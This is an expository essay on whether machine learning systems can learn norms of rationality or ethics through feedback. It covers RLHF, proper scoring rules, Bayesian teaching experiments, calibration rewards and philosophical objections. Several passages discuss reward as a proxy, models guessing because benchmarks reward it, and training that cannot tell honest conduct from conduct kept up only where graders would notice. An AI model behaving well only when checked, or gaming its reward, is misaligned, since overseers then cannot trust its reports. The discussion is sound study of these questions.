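# Whether machine learning systems can genuinely learn what is rational or good through feedback

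## What it means for a machine to learn a standard from feedback

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems in which programmers leave much of the behaviour unwritten and use a training procedure to adjust the system until it does well. The procedure relies on feedback, which is any signal about how well an output did that the procedure uses to change the system. Developers now use feedback to make systems reason more reliably and refuse harmful requests, but people disagree about what a system acquires through this training. Some think it can learn standards of rationality, and perhaps of ethics, much as a person does. Others think it only reflects what its designers chose, or that reward can never give it a norm, a standard by which a belief, inference or action counts as correct or incorrect, right or wrong.

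The dispute over whether machines can learn predates machine learning. In a 1950 paper on whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation, the mathematician Alan Turing discussed a remark that Ada Lovelace made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this left open whether a machine could learn, since Lovelace only lacked evidence that the machines of her day could. Turing answered the stronger claim that machines never do anything new by arguing that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also thought that people underestimate how much work it takes to figure out consequences.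 A machine that only draws conclusions from what its makers put in may still surprise them, because they never drew those conclusions themselves.

Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult's. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He described educating the machine with rewards and punishments, where a punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely to. The machine does not need to have feelings for this definition to apply. Turing taught one small child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

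Turing thought reward could be only part of teaching because it conveys limited information. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Today's language models have something like this, since they learn from a vast amount of text before they receive any reward.

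Turing also noticed that the idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation describe completely how it will react and so should not be able to change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it, which made Lovelace's dictum that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do look strange to him. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". Much of the later argument concerns that other criterion, because behaviour can satisfy a teacher without meeting the standard the teacher had in mind.

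### One step of training

Modern training follows Turing's outline but involves more arithmetic. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a good map from such lists to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A neural network is such a map, with a great many adjustable numbers called weights.

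Suppose that the picture shows a cat and the network's output amounts to a 30% probability of "cat". The training procedure scores this output with a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, here about 1.20. The procedure then works out, for every weight w, how fast the loss L would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

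new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After one step the network might give "cat" 32%, for a loss of about 1.14. The procedure repeats this over many pictures. No line of the program mentions whiskers. If the network comes to respond to whiskers, it does so because responding to them lowered the loss.

A network could achieve low loss on the training pictures by memorising them, so developers also test it on pictures held back from training, as Hanada explains. The same precaution matters for standards of reasoning and conduct, where the cases that count are usually ones nobody has marked in advance.

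Cat recognition is supervised learning: for each training example someone has supplied the correct answer. In reinforcement learning the system receives only a reward, a number that training tries to increase. The system has a policy, its way of choosing an output in each situation. It tries an output y for an input x and gets a reward r, and the simplest learning rule changes each weight by

η × (r − b) × ∂ log π(y|x)/∂w

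where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that output and b is a typical reward for comparison. Outputs that earn more than b become more probable and outputs that earn less become less so, which is close to what Turing described. A label identifies the right answer even when the system produced a different one. A low reward reveals only that this attempt went badly, and the system has to find a better one for itself.

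### Where the feedback comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which does not yet make it a good assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training. The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The further training changed how the model used a fact that both models already had.

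Part of that further training is supervised: the model learns to reproduce good answers, word by word. Human-feedback training works on whole answers and on comparisons between them. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

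P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal rewards each have an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

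In training from human feedback, the reward is a prediction of what people would prefer, and people can prefer a false answer that reads well. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives that as a reason to restrain the optimisation. Verifiable rewards avoid this weakness because a program checks the output, for instance by running tests on code or passing a proof through a proof checker, so the score does not depend on anyone's impression of the answer. They suit a narrower range of tasks, since a program must be able to check the answers.

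Feedback can also come from a model that applies written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of principles, and the critiques are the training signal. This requires much less human labelling, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* points out that the finished model's behaviour then depends on the quality of the principles. It must also depend on how well the model applies them, since few people will check each critique.

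### What people choose and what training sets

Critics of machine learning sometimes say that a system merely executes its "designed parameters". This phrase conflates the system's parameters with its design choices. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the network's weights. Nobody designs the weights, because training sets them, and a person who inspected one could seldom say what it was for. The design choices people make are the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the objective (the quantity that training is set up to increase or reduce), the learning rule and the evaluators.

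Some standards are choices with no theorem behind them. Hanada introduces the usual method for fitting a model to data with the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times out of 20. The method picks the probability of heads that would make this outcome most likely, which is 0.85. Hanada acknowledges that the method is a choice that many people find natural, and that anyone who prefers another has to convince others that it is legitimate. So even this simple exercise starts from a human judgement about what counts as a good fit.

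Design choices also shape behaviour that nobody intended. Hanada recalls automatic subtitles that handled a colleague's Indian accent but failed on his own Japanese one, and half-jokingly suspects a bias in the data. No engineer would have written a rule to produce that failure. If the data were at fault, people contributed to the failure by choosing the data, but they did not set the weights that produced it. Both facts matter to the question of where a system's standards come from.

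The boundary is less clear in practice than in definition. In human-feedback training, the reward model is itself a network with learned weights, so this part of the objective is also learned. People also shape the result by training several systems and keeping the one that does best. Turing expected this kind of selection, and compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

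Both defenders and sceptics of machine learning can accept that people chose the objective and that nobody wrote the weights. They disagree about how far people's choices determine what the system ends up with. The fact that people made those choices cannot settle this alone, since nobody chooses their own inheritance or early education either.

### Rationality and goodness

"Rational" covers at least two standards. Epistemic rationality concerns belief: what to believe, and how strongly, given the evidence. Instrumental rationality concerns action: choosing means that suit one's ends. The branch of AI that deals with decisions has mostly worked with a formal version of instrumental rationality, on which an agent should take the action a with the highest expected utility,

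EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

that is, the value U of each possible outcome o, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reviews four conceptions of rationality that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished, the most realistic of which allows for limited computing power, and finds maximisation of this kind under all of them.

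The formula does not specify which outcomes deserve a high value, so a burglar who picks the quietest window may be maximising expected utility. Moral goodness is the standard by which actions, characters or outcomes count as right or wrong, better or worse, whatever the agent wants. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that anyone who both equates rationality with utility maximisation and treats it as the measure of acting well can no longer describe a person as rational but unethical. It proposes calling utility maximisers "ethical" and reserving "rational" for something broader. That usage seems unhelpful, because it could make the burglar ethical, but the reason behind it is sound. Evidence that a system has learned to reason well, or to get what its objective rewards, is not by itself evidence that it has learned what is good.

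Human behaviour cannot simply stand in for any of the three standards. In the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about a woman with a history of activism. Many judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the first description can never be more probable than the second. A system that learned perfectly from these people's answers would learn the same mistake.

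Epistemic and instrumental rationality can be checked against something other than people's opinions. A forecast can be compared with the weather, and a route can be tested by whether it reaches the town. A single result is weak evidence, since a careful forecast can fail and a foolish one can come true, but over many cases careful methods usually do better than foolish ones. Goodness may have no such check. Training can draw on people's moral judgements, but those judgements might themselves be wrong. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), which develops a way for people to teach machines norms by instruction and testimony, concedes that a norm learner could pick up outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes, and contends that moral norms need a grounding in more than empirical matters. Someone who identifies goodness with the welfare of those affected could reply that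 welfare is at least partly observable, but that identification is itself a moral claim, which no measurement of welfare would confirm.

### Three grades of learning a norm

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "learn", which has weaker and stronger senses. A system might, for example, learn not to overstate its confidence. The standard here is calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. About 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence should be correct.

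A system conforms to a norm when it behaves as the norm requires, for whatever reason. For example, a system that gets 60% of its training questions right could learn to attach "60% sure" to every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though its stated confidence would be the same for unreliable answers as for reliable ones. On questions about medieval land law, where it is right 30% of the time, it would still claim to be 60% sure.

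A system tracks a norm when it conforms because it responds to the features that make the behaviour correct, so that the behaviour carries over to new cases. The tracking system would state less confidence about medieval land law because it had less information about that subject. Tests on unfamiliar material can distinguish it from the system with the fixed phrase, although no finite set of tests covers every case.

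A system is governed by a norm when it treats the norm as a standard for its own conduct and can use it to correct both itself and its teachers. If the people who compare answers keep preferring the ones that sound certain, a system that merely follows its reward will come to sound certain. If it were governed by a norm against overstatement, it would count its overstatements as mistakes even when they earned reward, and it would count the raters' preference as a mistake too. It is harder to show that a system is governed in this way, because training can also reward it for saying that it is correcting itself.

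Turing made nearly the same distinction, between "rules of conduct" and "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct, as he used the term, are precepts that one can act on and be conscious of, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. A trained network certainly has laws of behaviour, and the dispute is over whether any of its regularities could also be rules of conduct for the network itself.

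Research on artificial agents shows the same gap between following a norm and understanding it. In the experiments of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), agents learn the norms around them and then comply. The paper notes that people also decide when a norm makes sense to follow and adapt it to new circumstances, because they can reason about what it is for. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asks whether an agent can learn norms passively at all, or whether norms have to come about through new forms of feedback between a system and the people around it.

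Those who say that machines can genuinely learn rationality or ethics usually mean tracking. If a system becomes less confident when its evidence is weak, on subjects it was never trained on, they see no reason to deny that it has learned. Those who say that the system only reflects its design grant that it conforms, and many grant some tracking, but they credit the standard to the people who set the objective. They think the system lacks the standing to question that objective, which is part of being governed by a norm. The argument that reward cannot instil norms also requires the system to be governed by a norm, in a demanding sense. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a norm removes some actions from consideration altogether, whereas a reward can only make them less attractive, and a large enough gain will outweigh that. *Norms at a Price* (2026) adds that this kind of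 training cannot distinguish compliance in all circumstances from compliance only where someone would notice a violation. A system that admitted doubt only where graders could check its answers would earn the same reward as one that admitted it everywhere.

There are four main views: that machines can learn rationality from error; that they can learn ethical judgement from experience; that their learned behaviour only reflects their design, as the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued against Norbert Wiener in 1960; and that reward can teach them what is penalised but not norms. These views differ on whether a machine can learn more than its teachers supplied, whether training teaches the standard itself or only the measure of it, and whether the trained system follows a norm or reproduces a pattern.

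## The case that rationality can be learned from error

Events can show that a forecast or plan was wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. Training that keeps reducing these errors will therefore favour habits of prediction and choice that make them less likely. Many of those habits look like norms of rationality, such as matching confidence to evidence or relying less on sources that have often been wrong. Those who think machines can learn rationality from error conclude that nobody has to write these norms into a machine, because a learner that breaks them will make more errors than one that follows them, and training will move it towards following them.

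The argument needs a reliable connection between making fewer errors and following the norms of rationality. Theorems about belief and choice show such a connection, but they rely on assumptions that real training often doesn't meet.

### Why honest confidence pays

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between a stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the event has probability p, the expected score is

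p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster is scored by squared error. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting certain rain gives 0.30. If p is the true probability and q is the report, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p, so no report does better than the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the logarithmic and spherical scores as further examples.

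Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Consider an event with probability 0.7, and a loss equal to the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome. Reporting 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30, so a learner trained on that loss would learn to exaggerate.

The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling cases apart. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, someone who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average loss of 0.21. Someone who recognises that half the days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half a 50% chance, and reports those numbers, is equally well calibrated but has a lower average loss of 0.17. The score therefore favours a forecaster who tracks a norm by responding to evidence over one who merely conforms to it by repeating a fixed phrase.

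The result assumes that somebody records the outcome correctly, that the forecast does not change the outcome, and that the forecaster has nothing to gain except a good score. A prediction that a bank will fail can violate the second assumption by starting a run on the bank. Even if all three assumptions hold, the score can only correct errors on the kinds of question that come up in training.

### Keeping up with the best adviser

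A comparable result for choice concerns a learner who must follow one of 10 advisers in each of 1,000 rounds. After each round, the learner finds out the loss that each adviser's recommendation would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the exponential-weights rule, the learner starts by giving every adviser equal weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how sharply the weights respond to losses, and picks the next adviser at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. With η at about 0.136, an adviser with a loss of 1 keeps 87% of the previous weight.

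The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the adviser who turns out to have been best. With N advisers and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The best choice of η makes this bound equal to √((T/2) × ln N), which for 10 advisers and 1,000 rounds is about 34, or 0.034 a round. With 100,000 rounds it falls to about 0.0034 a round. The proof uses the advisers' total weight, which shrinks quickly if the learner keeps losing but can never fall below the best adviser's weight, so the learner cannot lose much more than the best adviser does.

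The bound holds wherever the losses come from, even if they are chosen by an opponent who knows the rule but not each random draw. The theorem does assume that the learner sees the losses from advice it did not take. An agent in the world often learns only how its own action turned out, and the guarantees are then weaker. The learner's actions may also change what happens later, which makes the best adviser's record in these events a poor guide to what would have happened if the learner had followed that adviser throughout. The guarantee is also relative to the advisers available, so if all ten are bad, the learner will end up little worse than the least bad of them. Since the losses can measure anything, the theorem addresses how well a learner pursues a given goal and not whether the goal is good.

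### Learning to revise beliefs

A proper score rewards good probabilities without specifying how to arrive at them. The usual standard for revising beliefs is Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how strongly it predicted the evidence. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind explained how a network could come to follow this rule without being programmed with it. The network is trained on many different tasks from one family, so that it learns how to learn each new one.

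A simple case uses two kinds of coin, equally common, one of which lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. In each training episode someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly while the network predicts each toss. After one head, Bayes' rule makes it 80% likely that the coin is the kind that favours heads, so the probability of another head is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The network can find this number without the rule. Among the training episodes that begin with a head, 68% continue with a second one, and under a proper score any other prediction has a higher average loss. The same holds after every other run of tosses. A network that minimises its loss over all episodes therefore predicts as a Bayesian would, even though its weights stay fixed during each episode and only its memory of the tosses changes.

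Ortega and colleagues also give a regret bound for the ideal predictor. If the true source of a sequence had probability P in the training mix, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source from the start by at most ln(1/P), however long the sequence. For ten equally common sources, the bound is about 2.3. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* defines the Bayes-optimal predictor as the one with the lowest average cumulative regret over the tasks in the mix.

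This derivation assumes that the true source is one of those in the training mix. A network trained only on the two kinds of coin above would predict poorly on a coin that alternates strictly between heads and tails. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the network must also be flexible enough to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must converge fully.

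Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The tasks were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal behaviour. They trained small networks with a memory on episodes of 20 steps, ten times for each task, and the trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. They then looked for a translation between the internal states of the two kinds of agent. A match between states was weak evidence by itself, since untrained networks often matched about as well, but the translated states also produced nearly the right outputs.

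What such a network learns still depends on how people set up its training. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its average return, regardless of risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk, or that behaved differently when they lacked knowledge. Many people behave in these ways too, and it is not obvious that they are irrational. Reducing error cannot settle whether they are when the disagreement is over which errors should count most.

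Language models come from a much messier version of the same process. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that next-word training uses a proper score, since the loss is logarithmic, and that a prompt can take the place of the coin tosses. It also reports that real language models pass only some of the tests for Bayesian prediction. For instance, reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions, even where a Bayesian would treat the order as irrelevant.

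### Teaching language models by Bayesian example

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap that ordinary training leaves. A language model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. There were only 624 possible users, so the researchers could build a Bayesian Assistant that computed the exact probability of each set of preferences after every round. To measure learning, they tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights after each round.

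Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, stayed at 37%. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

The researchers then trained three models in two ways. In "oracle teaching" the models learned to reproduce the user's true choices. In "Bayesian teaching" they learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many mistakes in the early rounds. All the training used flights, but the tests also included hotels and a shopping task with real products, for which a Bayesian solution is hard to write down.

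| Task | Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
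| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

*Final-round accuracy in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues.*

The transfer to hotels and shopping is good evidence that the models learned something more general than facts about flights. It is less clear that they learned it from error. Oracle teaching, which shows the models what users really chose, is closer to learning from the world, and it raised accuracy considerably. But the models did better when they copied a teacher that people had programmed to follow Bayes' rule. By Ortega and colleagues' reasoning, predicting true choices should also lead to Bayesian prediction, given enough data, so the difference probably arises because data are limited. After one round nobody can know what the user will choose next, so the true choice is partly noise, while the Bayesian guess shows what the evidence so far supports.

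When human users, 500 in all, replaced the simulated ones, the models with Bayesian teaching still beat those with oracle teaching, but they now also beat the Bayesian Assistant itself. The Assistant's calculations assumed that people's choices would fit their stated preferences, which was not always true of real people. So once its assumptions failed, the exact form of the norm worked worse than an approximate, learned version. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the benefits extend to larger models or to models trained to reason in words.

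*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* claims that AI takes its standard of rationality from a description of how people reason. This experiment does not fit that claim well, because it used Bayes' rule as the standard, and people fell far short of it.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, asked in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* whether the models merely act like Bayesians. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, against 69% after oracle teaching. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed, it usually leaned towards the Assistant's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from activity in the middle of the network, and these were closer to the correct Bayesian probabilities after Bayesian teaching.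 Inserting different estimates partly changed the recommendations. Transplanting the better estimates into the oracle-taught model improved it, but it still did worse than the Bayesian-taught one. The model therefore seems to hold something like beliefs and make some use of them, though the accuracy of the estimates did not predict how closely its choices followed the Assistant's.

### When the score rewards guessing

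If feedback can teach good reasoning, it can also teach bad reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such behaviour persists because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, any guess that might be right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

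Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the break-even level of confidence. The right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so somebody has to choose it. Weather records can help a model learn how likely it is to be right, but not how confident a doctor's assistant should be before it answers.

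Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to pretraining, even though it uses a proper scoring rule. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text, and a good imitation of text about birthdays will include dates the model has no way of knowing. A model can therefore be well calibrated about which words come next and still state falsehoods. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

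Damani and colleagues tried to repair the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has probability p of being right does best to report q = p, and its expected reward is then p². It therefore gains by finding the answer most likely to be right and also by being honest about it. A wild guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average if the model admits that it is a guess, and loses 0.8 if the model claims certainty.

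Not every proper score works in this combination. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at best about −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier term avoids this problem because it is bounded.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

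| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

*Results of Damani and colleagues for the model trained on multi-paragraph questions.*

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are those expected from a model with near-total confidence in every answer. At 100% confidence, a model that is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37, and one that is right 53.9% of the time has an error of 0.46. The model trained with this reward became better calibrated on the training task only because it got more answers right, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term nearly removed the error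 on the training task and roughly halved the base model's error elsewhere. This is evidence of tracking, but the tracking was far from complete, since an average gap of 21 percentage points remained on unfamiliar questions.

Other researchers have rewarded models for declining to answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model received full reward either for a correct answer or for saying it was unsure. On a set of factual questions, it learned to decline 55% of the time, mostly where it would have been wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. The model could have earned full reward by declining every question, so the reward alone cannot explain why it kept answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values reduced wrong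 answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Researchers still use the Brier term. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on how much a model's answers vary.

### Whether feedback can support the norms themselves

All of these experiments assume a standard, such as calibration or Bayes' rule, and test whether training can produce behaviour that meets it. A more ambitious claim is that the standards themselves can come from feedback. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a version of this in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He pictured the reasons for and against a belief as weighted inputs to a network whose output is the belief's credibility. When beliefs turn out to be true or false, feedback adjusts the weights. On this view, nobody has to know the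 right weights beforehand or be able to state them as exceptionless rules. A juror could learn to give less weight to a witness's confident manner without forming a theory of testimony.

Larry Laudan had made a related proposal about scientific method in the 1980s. He held that a rule of method is shorthand for a claim about means and ends. "Use blind trials" amounts to "if you want to find out whether a drug works, use blind trials", and this is good advice only if blind trials reveal more than the alternatives. People can learn from experience whether they do. Researchers began to conceal who was receiving the real drug once they had learned how much the expectations of patients and doctors could affect the results. On Laudan's view, people can discover a norm of reasoning much as they discover that a drug works.

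Hilary Putnam, in "Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized" (1982), and Harvey Siegel, in his replies to Laudan, objected that this reasoning is circular. Anyone learning from the record of blind trials has to decide which trials were sound, how strongly their results support the method, and whether the lesson carries over to new drugs. Each decision relies on norms of evidence. If those norms are also justified by their record of success, judging that record requires norms again. Siegel concluded that the norm of fitting belief to evidence cannot get its authority from being a useful means, because we need that norm to establish that anything is a useful means. Putnam argued more broadly that facts about which methods succeed cannot replace the norms of reason, because we use those norms to decide what counts as success.

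An example that Putnam borrows from Nelson Goodman in the Gifford Lectures' *The Project of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates how much a learner must bring to its feedback. As far as Putnam knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard has been able to speak Inuit. A crude learner might conclude that an Inuit speaker called Ukuk would lose the language on entering. Goodman answers that this conflicts with a better-established regularity, that people do not lose a language by entering a new place. Putnam replies that he would have known better as a child, long before he could have compared the evidence for the two regularities, and he suspects that some of this good sense is innate. Ukuk's visit would expose this mistake, but countless other silly generalisations would still fit everything the learner had seen. The learner needs an inductive bias to avoid them, and at least some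 of that bias must be present before the feedback arrives.

The best reply to the circularity objection is that a learner can use a norm before anyone has justified it. An infant expects unsupported things to fall without having a theory of evidence, and a network's training procedure adjusts weights without first judging whether adjustment is reasonable. Once learning has begun, the learner can correct the habits it started with, because a method can fail by its own standards. For example, an astrologer who counts hits and misses honestly may find that the horoscopes do no better than chance. People improve their reasoning in the same way, since nobody steps outside all norms of evidence to inspect them. If the objection were sound, it would therefore also show that people can't learn rationality from error.

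This reply explains how a learner with roughly sound habits can improve them, but it does not help a learner whose habits are bad enough. Someone who expects whatever has failed in the past to succeed next time will treat that policy's own record of failure as a reason to keep it. Laudan accepted that his account needed a starting rule, which was roughly to prefer methods that have served the same end well in the past, and he defended it because all sides already accepted it. Siegel could fairly answer that agreement does not make a rule correct. The dispute over ultimate justification therefore remains open, but a machine could learn a great deal about good reasoning without settling it, provided that it starts with habits that respond to error in the right direction. In the experiments above, people supplied that starting point when they chose the scoring rule, recorded the outcomes and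 set the weights to move towards lower loss.

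## The case that ethical judgement can be learned from experience

People can check a forecast against the weather, but they may have no such check on a moral judgement. Those who think machines can learn ethics from experience therefore have to explain what would correct a machine's mistakes. The philosopher Peter Railton answers that moral judgement grows out of understanding other people, and that a learner who misunderstands them will keep making bad predictions about them.

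Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks how a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns. By this he means that it could reliably detect the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and respond to them appropriately. This is close to tracking a norm. A care robot with this capacity would notice that a patient had agreed to a treatment out of fear, even if nobody had given it a rule about frightened patients.

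### How infants might learn ethics from prediction

Railton starts with language. Infants hear a great deal of speech, though they receive so little explicit instruction that many researchers concluded they must be born with a grammar. In their first weeks they already show more surprise at unusual sequences of sounds, which suggests that they form expectations and notice when these fail. Railton thinks they learn about people in the same way. A carer's behaviour is easier to predict if the infant treats the carer as wanting things rather than merely moving, so failed predictions push the infant towards a model of other minds. By nine months infants can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and by twelve to sixteen months they can connect means to goals.

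To understand other people well, an infant needs a model of them that is not centred on itself. Foraging animals map where things are in relation to themselves, but they also build maps that do not depend on where they stand. Railton argues that infants map their social world in both ways. They watch how people treat third parties and learn who is reliable and competent, and this influences whom they later imitate, whether or not they feel personally tied to them. Moral evaluation needs the same ability, because it requires understanding what matters to other people from a standpoint other than one's own.

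Children also act on what they have learned. In their second year they will try to help a stranger finish a failed task, without encouragement or a promised reward. At three or four, in a range of cultures, they question rules from authority figures if they think the rules are unfair or unduly harmful, and they give that as their reason. Children who had learned only to please adults would be expected to obey. This questioning looks like an early form of being governed by a norm, since the children use a standard to correct the people teaching them.

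Railton concludes that general-purpose learning could give a machine ethical sensitivity without a special moral faculty. He finds some support in brain imaging. Moral judgement relies heavily on a network of regions that people also use for remembering, imagining possible futures and inferring what others think. He warns that it is too early for a definite picture.

On this view, a machine would not need human feelings to learn ethical judgement. Railton compares ethics with translation. A program might translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "snows of previous years" without feeling any nostalgia. Programmers would not need to supply a complete set of principles either. The principle that promises are binding does not specify when changed circumstances release someone from a promise, and Railton thinks this kind of understanding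 comes only with experience.

The evidence from children makes it unlikely that their ethics consists only of what adults have told them. It is weaker evidence that they learn ethics through prediction, since they may be born with a tendency to help and share. Railton himself thinks infants start with some dispositions, which he calls priors. These include curiosity and a readiness to trust their own senses, and other people, until experience gives them a reason to stop. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never have the experiences that could provide that proof.

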